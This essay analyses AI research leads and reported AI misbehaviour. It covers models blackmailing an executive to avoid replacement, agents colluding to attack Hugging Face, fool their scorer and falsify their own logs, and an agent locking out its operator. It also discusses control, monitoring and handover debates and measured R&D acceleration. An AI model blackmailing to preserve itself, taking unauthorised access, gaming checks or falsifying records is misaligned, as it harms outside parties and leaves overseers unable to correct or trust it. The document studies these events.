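To use a research lead for itself, an AI would need to have a goal its builders didn't intend, take far more than anyone had granted it, and keep going while people tried to stop it.

### Blackmail in an invented office

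In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called *agentic misalignment*, in which a model independently and intentionally chooses a harmful action. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of the email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model had instructions to promote American industry. It then read that an executive was about to replace it with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

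In a post quoted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic reported that systems from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do such things. It attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error.

The assigned goal explains some of this, since a model that lets a system with a different goal replace it fails to achieve its own. But many models also resorted to blackmail when the replacement would have shared their goal. That looks more like the self-preservation Omohundro predicted, though a model trained on many stories about computers resisting shutdown might write the same emails. With no goal conflict and no threat of replacement, the models almost never did anything harmful. Explicit instructions against harmful behavior reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

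The main criticism is that Anthropic built the scenario to produce this result. It left the model no harmless way to prevent the replacement and put the affair where the model would find it, so blackmail was the obvious next step in the story. The 96% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office, and Anthropic knew of no real case when it published. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. One would expect the opposite if the model had merely been playing along with an obvious fiction. However, what a model writes about its situation isn't a reliable guide to what caused its behaviour.

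That difference also makes later results hard to interpret. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never behaved this way but often remarked that it was being tested. The improvement could be due to better training, or to the model having learned to recognise this kind of scenario.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large number of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, and many of them then attacked Hugging Face.

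OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. Within hours of making contact, the agents had a way to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that the hundreds of agents involved seemed to attack Hugging Face, an outside company, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to get past.

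The agents were well organised. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work traceable to it. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the rest. They also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

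The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined anyway, though at least one refused. In the version posted on LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, METR paraphrases an agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to participate.

A person had assigned the goal, or at least the test the agents were trying to pass, but the agents took a great deal of access that the task didn't include. Nobody knows whether they would have stopped when told to. The attack wound down on 12 July because many of the runs ended, and METR doesn't know why so many ended at once. The agents directed one another with words such as "hold" and "stop", but an agent that follows another agent's signal might not obey a person who wants to end the whole project.

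We can't infer from METR's figures how likely an AI agent is to do this in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were at most 6% of them, but many of the others may never have seen the messages. Of the agents that joined the exchange, nearly 60% attacked. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says this took out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. One LessWrong reader still objected to the restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access American plane crash investigators get.

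Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what the company called a "real competitive cost".

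### Incidents since the summer

In October a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The goal was the hacker's, so the attack is evidence of how people can misuse agents, but very little evidence of what agents would do in pursuit of their own goals.

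A smaller incident in November is harder to classify. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an account by Sy Campos, whose company runs a group of cooperating agents. Campos's co-founder had asked about an old security flaw to test a product, and content filters then stopped the lead agent from working. An agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra, a newly released OpenAI model, took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked the co-founder out of his main means of controlling it.

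The agent took control that no one had given it. But it may have treated the lead agent as compromised and tried to protect the group, in which case it was doing an assigned job badly. A human employee could make the same mistake after a suspicious message from the boss's account. The description of the incident also comes from the company whose system was involved, and no outsider has investigated the incident the way METR investigated the July attack.

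### Chasing a score or seeking power

The agents in the Hugging Face attack more likely pursued an assigned score much too far than showed early signs of seeking power whatever the task. The trouble started with agents whose tasks were impossible, they spent most of their effort on the scorer, and they chose a target they thought would help them learn more about it. An agent that wanted power in general would have had little reason to care so much about how one test was marked.

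The simplest version of that reading, in which each agent cares only about its own score, doesn't fit the experiments in which agents put their own results at risk. Those experiments make more sense if the agents treated the test as a shared problem, since a general way to cheat would have helped every agent with an impossible task. Even so, cooperation on that scale is one thing that would make a power-seeking system dangerous.

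The two readings are hard to separate after the fact because access, allies and freedom from monitoring are useful for passing a test and for almost any other goal, a pattern called instrumental convergence. The difference should show once the agents no longer need these things for the score. Researchers could set up that situation and see whether the agents still seek them.

| Change | If agents are chasing a score | If agents seek power generally |
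|---|---|---|
| Tell them they have already passed | They stop looking for access | They keep what they have and look for more |
| Offer access that can't affect the score | They mostly ignore it | They take it |
| Announce that the run is about to end | They submit their answers | They try to keep running or prepare for later runs |
| Give them an unrelated task with no score | The behaviour mostly disappears | It continues |

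These tests would work only if the agents believed what they were told and didn't suspect a trap, and the blackmail experiments suggest that this is hard to arrange. Siren, a test that Anthropic released in November, at least varies the circumstances. According to Mowshowitz, it gives agents various temptations to escape from 26 closed environments, to find out what makes an escape more likely.

Researchers could also look for the cause in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outsiders would need to run the same models in similar situations, search the training data for similar incidents, and ideally train again with parts of that data removed. If removing a few hundred examples of successful cheating eliminated the behaviour, the cause would probably be a narrow habit; otherwise, something broader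 would be more plausible.

A model's habit of seeking access to score well could turn into a general tendency to seek power, without any developer intending it. Suppose developers train a model on thousands of tasks, and gaining extra access raises its score on many of them. The model could learn to seek access only where it helps, or it could learn to seek access everywhere, because that rule is simpler and did nearly as well in training.

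Neither reading shows a plan to exploit a technological lead. A system with such a plan would have to know it was ahead and act differently because of it, for example by staying quiet while its lead grew and acting before a rival caught up. The agents in July began a conspicuous attack within three days of first making contact. The agent that opened the main message board named a successor, but the successor carried on with the same test. Nothing in METR's account suggests that any of the agents compared themselves with another company's systems or wanted anything after the test was over. METR missed a small part of the communication, so it can't rule this out, but the July attack doesn't provide evidence that today's systems are waiting for the right moment.

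### Giving up control voluntarily

An AI system could also end up in charge without trying to take power, if people gave it authority because it made decisions faster or better than they did. A company with a lead in AI research would be the first to face the choice of whether to do this.

The argument from speed extends Gwern's point that people become the bottleneck. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, makes it in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a lecture at Harvard in which he speaks only for himself. He asks the reader to imagine a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and decide what to invest in, all better than competitors that combine people with AI:

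1. Human involvement would then only slow the company down.
2. Its managers and owners would have a strong reason to step back.
3. If the same happened across the economy, competition would push people out of control of commerce.
4. Markets might eventually serve the demands of machines as much as those of people, or more.

Ball opposes this outcome but thinks much of the AI industry silently expects it. *The Harvard Crimson* quotes his explanation: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable."

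The fourth step doesn't follow from the others. If shareholders still own the company, its profits go to them and they decide what to buy, even if no person has attended a meeting in years. Markets would serve the demands of machines only if the machines had demands and money of their own. Otherwise, Ball's company would be a very effective tool for its owners, which is closer to another outcome he mentions, in which a few people hold extraordinary power. But after years of stepping back, the owners might no longer understand the business well enough to try to take back control if they disliked a decision.

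The other argument is that AI would decide better. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, relying on unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that people should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. As Mills describes the reasoning, people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and refusing to let AI prevent disasters becomes irrational or even unethical once it can demonstrably do so better than any person.

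Self-driving cars are a favourable example because they make millions of similar trips and everyone agrees that a crash is bad. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand decisions, one needs about 3,000 decisions in a row without a failure. A fleet of cars can make that many in a morning, but nobody can test an AI by handing it the government of the world 3,000 times. People also disagree about what good government is, so they may not agree on what counts as a failure. A self-driving car also has limited authority, because its passenger still picks the destination.

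### Amodei's reply and his critics

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints the reply in full. He compares government by AI to autocracy, whose supporters have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security.

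He sees automating particular tasks differently. He wants AI to design drugs and write software where that is useful, and he had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to it. But he makes an exception for AI research. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one leading model after another without meaningful human supervision or understanding. This exception matters most for leads, because a short lead could grow through AI research, and waiting for people there would set the leader back most.

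Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to keep government by machines separate from the automation of work. A government could use AI to forecast the effects of its policies, draft its laws, monitor compliance and summarise the results. Each of these is a task, and elected politicians would still sign everything. But if they couldn't check any of it without asking another AI, they would have kept the legal right to decide while losing much of the ability. Amodei's principle would forbid giving up the right, but it doesn't specify how many tasks people can delegate before they lose the ability.

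Some critics doubt Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks such support is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public, apart from a 2023 company slide that he doubts Amodei wrote. Mowshowitz objects instead that no AI company has a workable alternative. He thinks every plan for building superintelligence ends in a handover, something worse, or an arrangement too unstable to last, and that the only other choice is not to build it.

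That seems the more important objection, because a sincere promise to keep people in charge doesn't provide a way to do it. Mowshowitz discusses a proposal from Boaz Barak of OpenAI to use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep untrustworthy ones from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. This depends on the trustworthy systems staying ahead, so it would make a lead in AI research a safety measure. Mowshowitz replies that it would also require a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

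Some people would welcome a handover. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the writer Scott Alexander as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that it was aligned, and when most of humanity would have agreed to this. The first question is harder for Alexander, because he assumes a certainty that current methods can't provide, but the second would remain even if researchers answered the first. Teslo also quotes an employee of a large AI company who doesn't want a handover but sees no other option after superintelligence, and people who think like that may do little to prevent it.

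### A limit on how far AI can get ahead

OpenAI had already moved away from fully automating its research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, the company had planned a fully autonomous AI researcher for March 2028 but in 2026 began to describe people and machines working in "tandem". On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if people couldn't understand what it was doing. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

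To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using *perplexity* alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next. If it gave each of them a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Two companies would have to measure it on the same text and in comparable units. It's also an incomplete measure of what an agent can do, because a model can become much better at hacking or research through later training and better tools while the perplexity of the model underneath stays the same.

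Thresholds would also change what a lead is worth. Suppose the leader reaches a threshold and needs three months to demonstrate its safeguards, with a rival seven weeks behind. The rival reaches the same threshold after seven weeks, and the two are level for the next six, however fast they were moving before. The leader then resumes with its seven-week calendar lead intact, but its progress lead has to build up from zero. If thresholds came often enough, no lead could grow very large.

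This works only if the rival stops too. OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. If a company stopped at the threshold for three months and a rival seven weeks behind kept going, the rival would be six weeks past the threshold when the company resumed. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI also says it would give up on superintelligence if building it meant people lost control of their future, and that every leading AI company should be willing to promise the same.

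## 2026: The speed-up measured inside the laboratories

Forecasts of how fast automated research would go ranged from about twice the old pace to thousands of times that pace. By 2026 AI was doing enough of the research that the speed-up could be measured, but the companies held nearly all the data. In August Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. The public result is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November.

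### Eleven weeks of access

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave the team free use of its models during the work.

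The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The speed-up factor is how many times faster the scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 than they rose before, based on a straight line fitted to each period. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, quotes METR's result of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before.

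Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor was closer to 1.3 or 3.

Some of the models behind this figure weren't available to the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR's factor was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, because it included these newer models. They also help to rule out the possibility that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. One could argue this from the released models alone, as thezvi notes. A single jump would have made Anthropic's models better without making its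 research any faster afterwards.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and there was no controlled comparison of Anthropic's progress with and without AI.

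### How much could be wrong with it

The confidence interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty about the method. Bot Mutiny reports that the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the true speed-up is smaller than 1.9, because part of the apparent gain comes from the low starting point.

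The old rate might also be a poor baseline. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR used, the factor falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. However, some of Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in 2025, so the baseline isn't a purely human pace, which biases the factor downward.

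The index also covers only tasks that are easy to check, which are the easiest to train for. The factor of two may therefore describe the AI abilities that are improving fastest, and research judgement could be improving more slowly.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would block further progress within twelve months. It wasn't confident in this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

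### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's staff reported much bigger gains than METR measured. According to The Indian Express, those using the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double the estimate staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the company by the same amount.

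Both numbers could be right. Suppose half of a project's original time went on training runs and experiments that staff can't shorten, and the other half on work they now do 12 times as fast. The formula for work that includes waiting gives

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

which is very close to the 1.9 that METR measured. Davidson and Houlden's simpler assumption, that labour and computing power contribute equally and more labour always helps, gives the square root of 12, or about 3.5. That is above the range METR found unsurprising. Either the staff overestimate their own gains, or extra work replaces experiments less easily than Davidson and Houlden assumed.

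If the next model makes staff 24 times as productive, the first of these formulas gives a speed-up of 1.92, hardly more than before, and the second gives 4.9. So a further rise in the polls without a rise in the measured pace would suggest that experiments have become the bottleneck, while a rise in both would be much stronger evidence of an approaching explosion.

The figures for code shrink in a similar way. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it thought this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Suppose coding is half of what a researcher contributes and the other half hasn't changed. Eight times as much code then makes the researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If labour is half of what research needs, progress becomes √2.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. The agreement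 with METR is partly luck, since both halves are round guesses. Some of the extra code is also worth less than the old code, because people now ask for charts and tools they wouldn't have bothered to make by hand.

Anthropic has also published an R&D Automation Index, which sorts its research tasks into six levels. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person oversees it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share at this level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude had not reached the top level, full autonomy, in any area Anthropic measured. If the 26% had become instantaneous and nothing else had changed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The rest of METR's speed-up would have to come from work that people and Claude do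 together. This is consistent with METR's interviews, in which staff said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them.

People don't watch everything the systems do, even when the systems are assisting them. At twice the old pace, people already rely on software to select what they look at. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions in advance and blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 of the roughly one billion that Anthropic analysed. Human reviewers received about 50 high-priority cases a week.

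### What Anthropic disclosed

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

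For a one-day lead, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 43 minutes. The difference matters more for safety rules that take effect at a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found that they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

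Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers of the public version therefore see a good argument from test scores and METR's word that it has seen other evidence.

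ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also promises that within weeks Anthropic will publish its own analysis of its pace.

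If the redacted details would help rivals speed up, as he says, then some of Anthropic's advantage consists of the private ideas that let a progress lead grow. Such ideas are also easy to steal, because a thief would need only a written description, not the model.

### Forecasts after the assessment

Few people had expected such a large speed-up. Greenblatt had predicted a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi, and METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, changed its forecast within five days.

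Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is close to the 1.72 obtained by counting 80% of METR's acceleration (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). They also put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high in November 2026.

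They focus on the *superhuman AI researcher*, which arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

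They reached these dates by several methods.

| Method | When the superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the staff's reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
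| Use a toy model by Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

*Research taste* is skill at choosing which experiments to run. Most of the simple methods leave out the extra speed from further automation, so their dates could be too late. The full model includes it, which is one reason its date is the earliest. If the runs must also match a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the model's date moves later, because AI's contribution then grew more slowly than in most of the runs that reach 1.7.

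The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use the same few months of data from one company, including staff estimates that METR gave very little weight. If the true value of METR's factor was 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24, close to what Greenblatt expected before the assessment.

Another problem with the last method is that keeping only the runs that match the data assumes the model is right and something unlikely happened. When an event occurs that had a 4% chance under a model, the model may instead be wrong. Lifland and colleagues also looked for errors in their model, but couldn't reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

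A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 still wouldn't make one day worth decades of progress. AI 2027 defines its superhuman researcher differently, and by its original speed-up factor, one day with that system is worth about twelve days of overall AI progress. The leader might also lose its advantage. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself.

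### Naam's case against a runaway

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI. In a guest essay on the blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without people, but with diminishing returns, so he doesn't expect runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

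Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's record of how its models performed on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Public tests suggest that the models can handle much longer tasks. Using a rule of thumb from Epoch AI, Naam expected GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but doesn't think that could explain so large a gap.

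An agent that succeeds at 86% of short tasks would rarely complete a long chain of them alone. If an eight-hour project consisted of 32 such tasks, and a failure at any of them ruined it, the agent would finish the project less than 1% of the time. But a person correcting each failure would have to step in only four or five times. A company could therefore do research much faster with these systems and still be unable to leave them unsupervised for a day.

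Naam's evidence and METR's don't contradict each other, because METR measured how fast Anthropic's people and systems progress together, while OpenAI's records are about what a system can do by itself. The factor of two also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. A better microscope might permanently double the pace of biology, but the pace wouldn't keep rising, because better biology wouldn't produce a still better microscope.

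Yudkowsky's reactor analogy gives a rough idea of what Naam's number would mean. If a loop sustains itself at a strength of 1, and ours is five to ten times too weak, its strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. An improvement worth 100 units then leads to a second worth 10 to 20, a third worth 1 to 4, and so on. The total is between 111 and 125 units, so the loop adds at most a quarter to what people and computers would have achieved without it.

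METR's assessment weakens this case in two ways. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models show faster progress than the public could see, and any estimate of the loop's strength has to fit the observed pace. METR also found no strong diminishing returns inside Anthropic, though it might have missed some. Neither finding changes OpenAI's records or the fact that Claude does not work with full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured. Even if the new data doubled the estimate of the loop's strength, the loop would still be two and a half to five times too weak by Naam's reckoning. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

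### What a lead is worth now

Putting METR's range into the lead formula gives the following values. Seven weeks is the median time a model has recently stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index.

| Speed-up factor | Lead of one day | Lead of seven weeks | Doublings of speed still needed to reach 3,650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 1.3 days | 9 weeks | 11.5 |
| 2 (METR's overall judgement) | 2 days | 14 weeks | 10.8 |
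| 3 (METR's high figure) | 3 days | 21 weeks | 10.2 |
| 12 (what staff report for themselves) | 12 days | 84 weeks | 8.2 |

Research at Anthropic would have to go about 1,800 times faster than it does now for a day to be worth ten years. The uncertainty in METR's figure makes little difference, because even if the whole company had sped up as much as its staff believe they have, most of the doublings needed to reach that speed would remain.

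At today's speeds, a difference in pace matters much more than a head start. If two companies start level and one doubles its pace for a year while the other doesn't speed up, the first ends up ahead by a year of progress at the old pace. METR studied only Anthropic, so its figures don't show whether rivals have sped up equally.

The pace may also keep rising. Lifland and colleagues give a factor of 1.2 for May and 1.7 for November, which can be extended in at least two ways. If the factor keeps growing by 42% every six months, it reaches 3,650 in about eleven years. But one could argue that only the part above 1, which rose from 0.2 to 0.7, comes from AI. If that part keeps multiplying by 3.5 every six months, the factor reaches 3,650 in less than three and a half years. Two data points are too few to show which curve is right, or whether either is.

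On both curves, software improvements could also run out before the factor reaches 3,650. Suppose the factor describes software alone, and 16 years' worth of improvements remain, which is the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. On the slower curve, the leader would use up all 16 in just under three years, when a one-day lead would be worth about 13 days. On the faster curve, it would use them up in about 19 months, when a one-day lead would be worth about 38 days. For the factor to reach 3,650 before the improvements ran out, the pace of research would have to double roughly every day.
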